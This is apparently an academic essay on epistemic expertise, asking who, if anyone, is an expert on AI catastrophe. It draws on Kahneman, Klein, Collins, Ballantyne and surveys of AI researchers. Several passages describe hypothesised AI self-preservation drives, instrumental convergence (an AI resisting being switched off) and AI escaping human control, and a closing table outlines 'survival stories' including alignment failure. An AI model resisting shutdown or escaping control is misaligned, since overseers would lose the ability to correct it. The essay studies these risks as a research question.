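Professionals often don't notice where their skill ends. Kahneman is most interested in people who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and little on long-term ones. An intelligence analyst who knows a conflict well may be right about next week and become just as confident about the next decade, where mistakes take years to appear and are easy to explain away. The engineers and weather forecasters Klein studied, however, usually resisted requests for judgments outside their competence. Klein and Kahneman suggest that standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes help people learn their limits.

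### Methods and practised tasks

A domain is hard to define by its method, although training often consists of learning one. Epidemiologists, insurers and baseball clubs all use statistics, sometimes with the same formulas, but they aren't experts in the same thing. Epidemiologists also interview patients, read laboratory results and build computer models of outbreaks. If each method were a separate domain, epidemiology would be split among several and would not be a domain itself.

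A defender of the account can reply that people become skilled at tasks rather than methods. An epidemiologist might practise using the first few case reports to estimate how fast measles is spreading, with statistics as one of her tools. Knowing a method doesn't guarantee skill at every task that calls for it. In an early study, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked statisticians and experts on research methods how large a sample they would use in various realistic studies. The participants, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, still chose badly when they relied on intuition, and failed to apply rules they knew.

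Treating the task as the unit raises the question of how finely to divide tasks. Kilov jokes that, given the evidence on surgeons, patients should ask whether a hand surgeon specialises in the left hand or the right. No two operations are identical, so we need some standard of similarity to call them the same task. Robinson et al. (2022) argue in *Context Matters in Expert Performance* that a leading method of assessing experts, which compares people's judgments of a controlled set of cases, has no theory of how to evaluate the similarity of problems outside the laboratory. Researchers can sometimes settle whether tasks are similar enough by measuring how much of an expert's advantage remains after each change, as Gobet and Simon did with random chess boards, but this only works for tasks with answers that somebody can score.

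Domains also have to be larger than single tasks to include most professions. Stichter (2015), in *Philosophical and Psychological Accounts of Expertise and Experts*, allows for this by saying that expertise can be in one skill or in a domain of related skills. A family doctor listens to chests, interprets blood tests and calms frightened parents. Practising one of these skills hardly improves the others, but they belong to one profession because patients need the same person to do all of them. Transfer between skills therefore can't explain the boundaries of a domain this large, and the explanation has to come from another account, such as one based on a shared subject or on how a community divides up its work.

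### The tasks behind a claim about AI catastrophe

Nobody has practised predicting AI catastrophes and then found out, over many cases, which predictions were right. On this account, AI catastrophe is a domain only if skill at some other task carries over to it. The most plausible candidates are testing AI models, threat modelling and forecasting.

Model testing gives the best feedback. Someone who tries to make an AI system write malicious code, or checks whether it can complete a difficult piece of software engineering, often knows within hours whether the attempt succeeded. The tester can then repeat it with small changes and learn which ones matter. A success shows that the system can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the tester asked in the wrong way, which the tester may not learn until somebody else succeeds. Testers also face the problem of Kilov's chess player, because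 a technique that reliably exposes the weaknesses of one generation of models may not work on the next.

The surgical evidence is a reason to be cautious about what a good tester can infer. Kilov cites another study, which found that performance on training simulators was a poor predictor of performance in the clinic. A staged test is also a kind of simulator, so someone can become very good at predicting what a model will do in these tests without becoming good at predicting what it will do in a company or an army, where people will use it in ways nobody tested.

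Threat modelling means working out how an attacker or a failure could cause harm, what steps would lead to that harm, and where someone could stop them. In ordinary computer security, analysts get some feedback, because hired testers and real criminals sometimes find a route the analysts missed. With AI catastrophe, analysts can test some of the early steps, such as whether a model gives useful advice on making a virus, but not whether the whole sequence would kill millions of people.

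Successful precautions make it harder to tell whether a warning was right. Before 2000, companies and governments spent heavily on repairing software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary. Someone whose warning about AI leads others to prevent a disaster will see the same outcome as someone who raised a false alarm. Because the warning may then look false, people can learn the wrong lesson from the outcome, as the typhoid physician did from predictions that caused the illnesses they predicted.

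Threat modellers can still learn from colleagues who find gaps in their reasoning. Mathematicians, who were on Shanteau's list of good performers, improve largely by checking proofs rather than waiting for events. *Why the Empirical Study of Non-philosophical Expertise Does not Undermine the Status* defends philosophers similarly, arguing that there is some evidence that experts can improve without direct feedback from the world. Colleagues' criticism can show that a route to catastrophe is possible, or that an argument for it is invalid. It is much less useful for deciding whether the probability is 1 percent or 20 percent, since both can be consistent with everything the critics know.

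Forecasts can be scored clearly when the question has a definite answer and a date. A forecaster who predicts how well AI systems will do on a test in six months can learn from the result and try again. Questions about catastrophe give much slower feedback. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent a year and another at 5 percent. The chance of ten years without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, on the first forecast, and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, on the second. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the first forecast by only about 1.5 to 1. Forecasters could not learn from an extinction at all, because none would survive it.

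Nobody has shown that skill at any of these tasks transfers to the whole question. Showing this would require a set of scored answers about AI catastrophe that separates good judges from bad ones, and no such set exists yet. Researchers can test narrower kinds of transfer, such as whether people who are good at testing models also forecast AI accidents well, or whether people who forecast well over six months also forecast well over five years. A positive result would make transfer to the whole question more plausible, but the evidence on brittleness is a reason not to assume it.

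In other areas where intuition is unreliable, people can often use a formula instead. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which statistical or mechanical methods beat professional judgment in 63 and lost in 8. But they add that building such a formula requires a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions that are unlikely to change much. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to build a formula from, as a bank does with thousands of past loans.

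Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but people can also reason step by step about things they have never done. Nobody had walked on the Moon before July 1969, but engineers had tested the rocket and the lander, and two months earlier the crew of Apollo 10 had rehearsed the descent to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. They could trust their judgment about the whole mission because they had practised most of its parts and understood how those parts fitted together. Someone assessing AI catastrophe can try to do the same, using model tests to learn what the systems can do and security exercises to learn what attackers could do with them. The estimate would still depend on how companies, governments and AI systems would respond to one another in a crisis, which nobody has been able to rehearse under realistic conditions.

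## Domains as communities of specialists

On the third account, a domain is the knowledge and skill that a group of practitioners shares and that newcomers acquire by joining the group. Family medicine is a domain on this account because one profession expects its members to have all of a family doctor's skills, which have little else in common. The account comes mainly from sociologists, who noticed that much of what specialists know is not in their textbooks.

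### Learning by immersion

In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. Journals had published detailed descriptions of the design, but Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written instructions alone. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory that already had one, or had talked at length with someone who worked there, and even they often failed at first. Collins calls what they picked up tacit knowledge, a term he took from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. It covers what people know how to do but have never written down, and sometimes could not put into words.

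Collins and his colleague Robert Evans built a general account of expertise on this idea, most fully in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). In their view, expertise belongs primarily to groups, and individuals gain it by spending time in those groups. A domain can include very few people, like the physics of gravitational waves, or almost everyone in a country, like speaking the national language, which children also learn from the people around them.

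Even reading the technical literature doesn't teach a newcomer everything a field's specialists know. In 1996 Joseph Weber, the physicist who had pioneered the search for gravitational waves, published a peer-reviewed paper that claimed new evidence of them. An outsider might have taken it for an important result. Collins had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists and knew that they ignored the paper because they had stopped believing Weber's claims long before.

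Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise that a person can gain from immersion. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a domain, such as designing a detector or treating a patient. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work as practitioners do, without being able to do it. Collins tested whether he had interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics. A physicist in the field wrote some questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them separately. Nine researchers in the field compared the answers without knowing who had written which. Seven could not tell which answers were the physicist's, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

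In a related experiment, colour-blind people pretended in writing to have normal vision, and judges with normal vision did little better than chance at picking them out. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among others who talk about colour, so they know what to say. When people with normal vision pretended to be colour-blind, colour-blind judges usually caught them.

Interactional expertise helps explain how a domain can be larger than any one person's skills. No single physicist could build a gravitational-wave detector. Some make the mirrors, some isolate them from ground vibrations, and others write the software that searches for a signal. They still work as one field because each can follow and criticise what the others say about their own work.

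On this account, the people who study AI catastrophe form a domain if the machine-learning researchers, virologists and security analysts among them can do the same for one another. Attending the same conferences would not be enough. Collins's test could help show whether they can do this. A virologist and someone who studies AI-assisted bioterrorism could both answer questions about laboratory work on viruses, and other virologists could try to tell from the answers which one is the virologist.

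A person can belong to a community of specialists without a formal qualification. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive rain fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and the British government restricted the sale of sheep. Officials expected the restrictions to last three weeks, but some lasted until 2012. Government scientists had based their estimate on how radioactive caesium behaves in clay, but the hills were mostly peat. They also suggested feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers knew hill sheep would hardly eat. Collins and Evans, who took the case from the sociologist Brian Wynne, count the farmers as contributory experts on hill sheep, although no university had trained them. Someone without a computer science degree who has spent years breaking into AI systems might qualify in the same way.

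Groups also compete over where a domain ends. In 1983 the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary-work" for the ways scientists set their work apart from other activities. One of his examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed that science was practical when competing with the clergy for authority, and theoretical and disinterested when competing with engineers. Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) describes professions as rivals for jurisdiction, the recognised right to deal with a type of problem. Americans in the nineteenth century took their personal troubles mainly to clergymen. Neurologists and then psychiatrists won much of that work, so the same troubles moved to a different domain.

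The economist Noah Smith raises a similar issue about religion in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*. Ballantyne had named the biologist Richard Dawkins as someone who strayed outside his field by writing about God, on the grounds that philosophers of religion find his arguments poor. Smith asks why the question belongs to those philosophers, when clergy and sociologists also study religion and Dawkins had been writing about it for at least a decade. People can likewise dispute whose field covers the question of whether AI will escape human control. Machine-learning researchers can say it concerns the systems they build, safety researchers can say they have studied it longest, and forecasters can say it is a forecast. If a domain is whatever territory a group manages to claim, no group has yet established its claim to this one.

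### Communities that certify themselves

Astrologers train newcomers, share a technical vocabulary and can tell a skilful reading of a birth chart from a clumsy one. On Collins and Evans's account, an experienced astrologer is therefore a contributory expert in astrology. But in a test by the physicist Shawn Carlson, published in *Nature* in 1985, astrologers matched people's birth charts to the right one of three personality profiles about a third of the time, as often as they would have by guessing. Astrologers can confirm that a colleague has mastered what they teach, but that doesn't give anyone else a reason to believe the teachings.

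Smith calls a group "epistemic squatters" if its members claim a set of questions, accept one another as the experts on it and deny outsiders any right to judge. He applies the term to two eminent groups. He argues that string theorists spent decades promising that their theory would become testable, and that "freshwater" macroeconomists, named after American universities near the Great Lakes, won Nobel prizes for models that bore little resemblance to real economies. Scholars in neighbouring fields criticised both groups, and Smith thinks these critics made headway only when they took their case to the public. Many string theorists and freshwater economists would reject his descriptions. A layperson trying to work out who is right would find that almost everyone able to judge belongs to the group or to its rivals.

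Miranda Vilchis (2025) argues in *Expertise Explained* that recognition by others is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise. Geologists mocked Alfred Wegener, a climate specialist, for proposing in the early twentieth century that the continents drift, but he was right. Andrew Wakefield had medical credentials and a paper in *The Lancet* linking a vaccine to autism, and his peers accepted him for a time, but his research was fraudulent. Miranda Vilchis adds that if recognition were enough, a person could become an expert surgeon just by avoiding other surgeons, and someone trusted by half the town would be both an expert and a novice.

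The Wakefield case is the more convincing of the two. Wegener was right that continents move, but he greatly overestimated their speed and never identified a force that could move them, which geologists had good reason to ask about. One correct answer, even a very important one, is limited evidence that he was reliable on the subject overall.

Miranda Vilchis proposes that expertise means performing a domain's representative tasks better than other people do, rather than being recognised as an expert. On this view, reputation only indicates expertise, as a white coat indicates that someone is a doctor. But somebody still has to decide which tasks are representative. Sprinters run 100 metres because athletics officials settled on that distance. Whether a family doctor should be able to set a broken wrist depends on how the medical profession divides its work, and the answer may differ between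 a city and a remote island. A community can therefore decide what belongs to a domain without being able to make its members reliable within it.

If so, membership is evidence of expertise but doesn't make someone an expert, and the evidence is stronger in some communities than in others. Smith points out that chemists can reliably make useful things happen with chemicals and tell others how to repeat the result, which cranks can't do. Someone who has worked as a chemist for 20 years has probably passed many tests of this kind. An equivalent test is harder to name in literature, religion or philosophy, so a long career there is weaker evidence that a person's conclusions are true. American judges rely on the same sort of evidence when they ask whether specialists generally accept a method.

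Agreement within a group is also weaker evidence when people join because they already hold the belief in question. Students don't have to believe in a particular heart drug before they train as cardiologists, so if most cardiologists end up recommending it, that is some evidence in its favor. Few people spend years learning astrology unless they already think it works, so agreement among astrologers that it works mostly reflects who chose to join.

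### Whom researchers have asked about AI catastrophe

Anyone who surveys experts on AI catastrophe first has to decide who counts as one. The research group AI Impacts selects people who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and has surveyed them four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, describes the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023 her team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at any of six venues, around 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied. The main question on catastrophe was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent. In the peer-reviewed report of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a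 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

A different group can give a very different figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending an event at Harvard University, using a question adapted from one AI Impacts had used. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper lists several possible reasons for the difference, including changes to the wording, more than two years of progress in AI, and the audience's self-selection.

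The latest edition is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, based on a survey from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment had risen from 5 to 10 percent, and the mean had risen to 18.3 percent. Across the three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or higher, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or higher. The doubling of the median may exaggerate the change, since the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can double the median.

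Among 11 or so dangers over the next 30 years, these researchers worried most about the spread of false information, not extinction. False information was a substantial or extreme worry for 83 percent of them, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. Portfolio rightly finds no contradiction, because someone can put the chance of a disaster at 10 percent and still worry more about problems that are already here.

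Some of the survey's other answers are a reason for caution about its forecasts. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave the same chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and AI Impacts does not know why they are 56 years apart. Grace sees little reason to think the survey's forecasts are highly reliable. She defends collecting them partly because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the answers show otherwise.

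The sample also probably underrepresents researchers at the frontier companies that build the largest AI systems, because those companies have been publishing less at the six venues. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site, describes interviews with a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10 percent. But Palisade Research, the non-profit that conducted the interviews, found participants through its own contacts, and safety teams were overrepresented. Palisade says its sample is not representative. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company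 pays her salary.

Severin Field used looser criteria in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people with either a year's experience in a machine-learning job or a peer-reviewed paper, and 111 responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The list also included about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts and participants in the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey, who make up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), rather than to estimate the probability of catastrophe. The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements.

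| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

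The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People in the first cluster tended to think that future AIs would be mere tools, that the risks were overstated, and that someone could always switch the systems off. People in the second expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. Most of the safety researchers were in the second cluster, but they numbered about ten at most. The two groups disagreed much more about whether people could still turn the system off than about whether a drive for self-preservation would emerge.

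For their 2026 study, Saeri and colleagues recruited a panel of people who work on the harms of AI. Members needed either two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory, a safety organisation or a government AI agency, or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team sent invitations, asked participants to suggest colleagues, and let people volunteer through a public form. The 272 participants came from 37 countries. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the project, mentions risk managers at financial firms, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors and government policymakers. A bank's specialist in AI risk could therefore count as an expert, while a leading machine-learning researcher who thought the dangers too far-fetched to study might not.

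Participants rated only the risks they considered themselves expert on, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The highest estimates were 21.5 percent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, affordable precautions, both fell to 12 percent, but all 24 risks stayed above 5 percent. The estimates cannot be combined into a chance that at least one catastrophe will happen, because nobody asked the panel how the risks depend on one another.

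This was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, which 214 people completed. Reading other people's reasons can correct misunderstandings, but it also made the panel something like a small community of its own, so the final answers are not 272 independent opinions.

Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a panel may be more worried than other experts, and that participants may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. However, overreliance on AI ranked eighth out of 24 risks when everyone on the panel chose the three that concerned them most, but twentieth when only self-declared specialists in that risk rated its severity. This is weak evidence because the two questions were different, but specialists don't seem to inflate every risk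 they work on.

### Whether unfamiliarity shows a lack of expertise

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself, since it could not achieve the goal if it were switched off. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another was scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field concludes that doubts about catastrophic risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

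The other possibility is that people learn these ideas because they are already worried. Philosophy has a similar pattern. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 72 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, against about 15 percent of philosophers overall. The specialists know the arguments better, but many people take up the subject because they already believe, so an atheist who works on logic need not conclude that more reading would change her mind.

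The link in Field's data is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Even a handful of safety researchers could produce much of this correlation, because they know the terms and strongly reject the idea that the risks are overstated. Recalculating it without them would show whether the link holds among everyone else.

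Field's survey included a small experiment that bears more directly on whether researchers are calm because they don't know the arguments. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read, then had them rate the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and it made little difference which text people had read. If ignorance of the arguments were the main reason, the warnings should have had a larger effect. Still, a five-minute excerpt covers little of the literature, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so Field could have missed a moderate effect.

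In 2023, AI Impacts asked a much larger sample of researchers how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. The overall median is therefore not the result of AI safety enthusiasts answering in large numbers. The result also counts against the idea that researchers are calm because they are unfamiliar with the subject, although the medians could hide a modest difference because respondents gave round numbers.

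Whether unfamiliarity matters depends on the concept. Another of Field's terms was coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should aim at what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Someone who has never heard of it could still judge very well whether an AI system might escape human control, so not knowing the term mainly shows that a person hasn't read certain authors. Instrumental convergence is more important, because it is one of the main reasons for thinking that a system with a harmless goal might resist being shut down. A researcher from any group who has never come across that argument is missing relevant evidence.

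But people can know an argument without knowing its name. Although only 21 percent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 51 percent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation. Some of those who agreed may have worked out the reasoning themselves or read it in a novel. Measuring only whether people recognise the term would classify them as uninformed.

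The safety researchers, for their part, knew somewhat less than the others about machine learning, particularly harder concepts such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. An unworried engineer could use this to argue that safety researchers fear systems they don't understand. But for both groups, the importance of a gap depends on what is missing. Not knowing how developers train today's chatbots would be a great handicap in assessing them, but not knowing about Markov random fields is not, because they have little to do with how those chatbots work.

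Collins's test would measure understanding better than a list of terms. Sceptical machine-learning researchers could write the strongest case for expecting a catastrophe, safety researchers could write the strongest case against, and each side could try to pick out the impostors. The economist Bryan Caplan has suggested a similar test for political opinions. A sceptic who passed would have interactional expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers could no longer attribute the disagreement to ignorance. Passing would not show which side was right, since a former astrologer could also pass as a believer in astrology.

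To find out how much of safety researchers' concern comes from selection, someone could survey applicants to AI safety training programmes when they apply and again a few years later, including those who were rejected or dropped out. If most applicants were already as worried as people in the field, their later agreement would mostly reflect what they believed at the start. If they arrived with mixed views and those who stayed became more worried, learning would be a better explanation, provided that the unconvinced hadn't left. Even then, the surveys alone could not show whether the change came from good arguments or from years among worried colleagues.

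## Domains as sets of questions

In the last of the four accounts, Ballantyne calls domains "fields" and defines each one by a set of questions. A field doesn't need a shared subject, a trained skill or a community. The questions of biochemistry make up one field, and a few questions about a single enzyme could make up another, even if no university has a department for it. Fields can also share questions, as when biochemists and molecular biologists study some of the same ones using different methods.

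On this account, an expert in a field has enough relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. A radiologist who hasn't seen a patient's scans can't reliably say whether there is a tumour, and neither can a patient who has the scans but lacks the skill to read them. Experts can leave some of their field's questions open and can disagree with each other. Ballantyne adds that when people call someone an expert on a vast discipline, they are usually describing the person's social standing rather than their ability to answer its questions.

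### AI catastrophe by stipulation

On this account, AI catastrophe becomes a domain once someone lists its questions. The list could contain just one, such as whether AI will cause human extinction before 2100, or it could include how each kind of catastrophe might start and which precautions would work. Arbitrary lists of unrelated questions also count as domains, so we learn very little by calling AI catastrophe a domain in this sense. It is harder to determine whether anyone has enough evidence and skill to be an expert in it.

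Ballantyne's standard allows experts to be wrong. Many of Isaac Newton's views were mistaken, but Ballantyne counts him as an expert on the physics of his day because he had enough of the available evidence and enough skill to assess it. In a field where the evidence is misleading, an expert can answer responsibly, with faultless reasoning, and still be unreliable.

By that standard, someone who had mastered everything now known about AI catastrophe might qualify as an expert, even if the evidence is too thin to give a layperson much reason to adopt their estimates. Comparing such a person to Newton is generous, since Newton's laws still predict the positions of the planets very accurately.

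### Hybridized questions

Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when people answer it by combining evidence and techniques from two or more fields. Sometimes only the evidence comes from several fields, as when a historian who can read both a weather record and a shipping register uses them to date a letter. Sometimes only the techniques do, as when interpreting one DNA sample takes both a biologist and a statistician. Often both do.

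His example of a thoroughly hybridized question is what caused the Cretaceous-Paleogene extinction, which wiped out all dinosaurs except birds about 66 million years ago. Palaeontologists can say which species disappeared and roughly how fast. Geologists can look for traces of an asteroid or huge volcanic eruptions in rocks of the right age, climatologists can work out how far dust would have cooled the planet, and oceanographers can study what happened to life in the sea. Someone who knew only the fossils could describe the extinction in detail without knowing its cause.

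A question can be hybridized without anyone realising. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers mostly studied free will by testing definitions against imaginary cases. Neuroscientists and psychologists have since claimed to find unconscious brain activity that precedes apparently free choices. If this evidence is relevant, a philosopher who knows every imaginary case may still not know enough to say whether people have free will.

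Judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe requires combining evidence and skills from different fields. A political scientist can read the results of a test on an AI model but may not be able to tell whether the testers tried hard enough to make it misbehave. A machine-learning researcher may have the statistical skill to analyse how often arms treaties fail but never have looked at the records.

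### The argument for modesty

Ballantyne uses hybridized questions to argue that people should be much less confident about many important matters. Experts commit what he calls epistemic trespassing when they pass judgment in another field where they lack the evidence or skills. Linus Pauling, for example, won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When researchers tested such doses and did not find the benefits, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

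Pauling plainly left his field, but experts who answer a hybridized question can trespass without noticing, because their own field does bear on it. Ballantyne argues that once they realise they lack another field's evidence or skills, they have reason to doubt that they reached their answer reliably, whether or not the answer is true. They should therefore become less confident in it, unless they have a good defence.

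Missing some evidence isn't always a problem. Ballantyne imagines a mechanic who can diagnose an engine fault with either a five-minute test or one that takes several hours. If the short test is reliable, the mechanic can use it and skip the long one. But people who know that a question is hybridized have reason to think that their own field's methods are not enough to answer it.

Ballantyne considers three defences and thinks that trespassers can rarely rely on any of them:

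- **The other field has nothing relevant to offer.** This is a fair thing to say about astrology. A machine-learning researcher might say the same about AI safety, but would have to know the field quite well to be entitled to dismiss it.
- **Evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the matter.** A proof that AI could never become dangerous would do this, but if somebody had one, it would be hard to explain why well-informed people still disagree.
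- **The trespasser's skills transfer to the other field.** Even if they do, the trespasser may still lack its evidence.

The evidence on transfer is discouraging, but some skills do carry over. In a study by the psychologist Samuel Wineburg, historians and school students tried to explain events at the Battle of Lexington, in the American Revolution, from conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other periods and places still beat the students, because they knew to ask who had written each document and why. People can also apply skills where they don't work. When researchers told schoolchildren how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked the captain's age, about three quarters of the children gave a number. One boy had added the animals together because he usually did that with such problems. An election forecaster could make a similar mistake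 by applying their usual methods to extinction.

Trespassers without a defence can learn the other field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did with the science of free will. They can also stick to narrower questions, or make conditional claims. For example, a virologist can say that if an AI system gave a terrorist a working design for a certain virus, the virus would probably spread faster than hospitals could respond. She can say this without having an opinion on whether the system could produce the design.

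What modesty requires is less clear when the judgment is a probability. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and one who puts it at 95 percent are both very confident about the outcome, so Ballantyne's argument applies to both. It doesn't follow that they should move to 50 percent, just as someone who knows nothing about volcanoes shouldn't think there is an even chance that Etna will bury the city of Catania tomorrow. Ballantyne leaves open how far confidence should fall. At the least, both researchers should expect evidence from other fields to change their figures, and shouldn't present them as findings of machine learning.

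### Authority over novices

Ballantyne's argument applies best to people who recognise that they are trespassing. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, thinks an explanation of why trespassing is wrong should also cover people who don't recognise it. He also thinks the explanation should depend on trespassers being experts, since anyone can make the mistake of judging without enough evidence. He argues that trespassing is wrong because it abuses experts' authority and neglects the vulnerability of novices, who rely on experts.

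This explains why the audience matters. If Pauling had told a cancer specialist that he believed in vitamin C, she could have explained what was wrong with the idea. When he told the public, many people could judge the idea only by his reputation. On DiPaolo's view, a computer scientist who guesses the probability of extinction in a workshop with security analysts and political scientists is likewise less open to criticism than one who announces the same figure on television as an AI expert. The viewers may not realise that expertise in AI covers only part of the question.

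DiPaolo's account doesn't replace Ballantyne's, because someone who trespasses in private misleads nobody but may still hold an unjustified belief. Laypeople have more reason to care about the abuse of authority, while people working out their own estimate have more reason to care whether they have enough evidence.

Experts could avoid misleading people by saying which of their claims fall outside their expertise. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, quotes the philosopher Mikkel Gerken's guideline that experts should qualify what they say when an audience may mistake it for expert testimony. Satta thinks this is not enough for a witness in court. In *Advocacy*, an interview study of 47 climate scientists, one objected to colleagues who move between topics without declaring where their expertise lies. But the interviewees also found areas of expertise hard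 to tell apart, and some thought scientific training might let them speak about neighbouring fields with more authority than a layperson. A computer scientist can easily follow Gerken's guideline when asked about biological viruses, but would find it harder when asked whether future AI systems will seek power, since it isn't obvious how much of that question belongs to computer science.

### Trespassing and discovery

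Trespassing can also be useful. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) argues that some major scientific discoveries would have been impossible without trespassers, and that interdisciplinary fields depend on experts from other fields. It recommends a more charitable attitude towards trespassers and better public education on recognising false information.

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had caused the extinction of the dinosaurs. He and his colleagues had found large amounts of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, in clay laid down when the dinosaurs disappeared. Many palaeontologists resisted the idea, but most scientists now accept that an asteroid impact was the main cause. A rule that only palaeontologists could speak about extinctions would have delayed the discovery.

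Successes like this don't show that trespassers are usually right. People remember Alvarez and forget most physicists whose theories about dinosaurs were wrong, and nobody has counted both groups. Ballantyne can also accept the example, because he distinguishes investigating a question from holding a confident opinion about it, and he doesn't object to outsiders investigating. Alvarez also worked with his son Walter, a geologist, and the nuclear chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel. Ballantyne recommends this sort of collaboration and compares it to an easement, a legal right to cross someone else's land.

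New problems may give outsiders a stronger reason to speak. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that experts in other fields had unusual responsibilities during the coronavirus pandemic, and that they might have been obliged to act in ways that would be irresponsible in a debate about vaccinations. AI catastrophe is also a new problem, and if everyone who lacked part of the relevant expertise kept quiet, there might be nobody left to discuss it. This is a reason for outsiders to contribute evidence and arguments, but it doesn't make anyone's overall estimate more reliable.

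### Dividing the question into parts

Ballantyne's advice to retreat to narrower questions suggests a way to study AI catastrophe. Researchers can divide the question into components, ask specialists about each, and combine the answers. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne do this with an argument that has two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
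2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each could be false in two main ways. This gives the four "survival stories" in the table. The questions follow the paper's wording, while the last column suggests what someone would need to study to answer them.

| Survival story | Component question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
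| Technical plateau | Will scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity? | Trends in AI performance; limits on chips, energy and training data |
| Cultural plateau | If not, will humanity ban such systems? | History of arms treaties; reactions to past accidents; methods of monitoring chips |
| Alignment | If there is no ban, will the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity? | How training shapes goals; competition for resources; commercial incentives |
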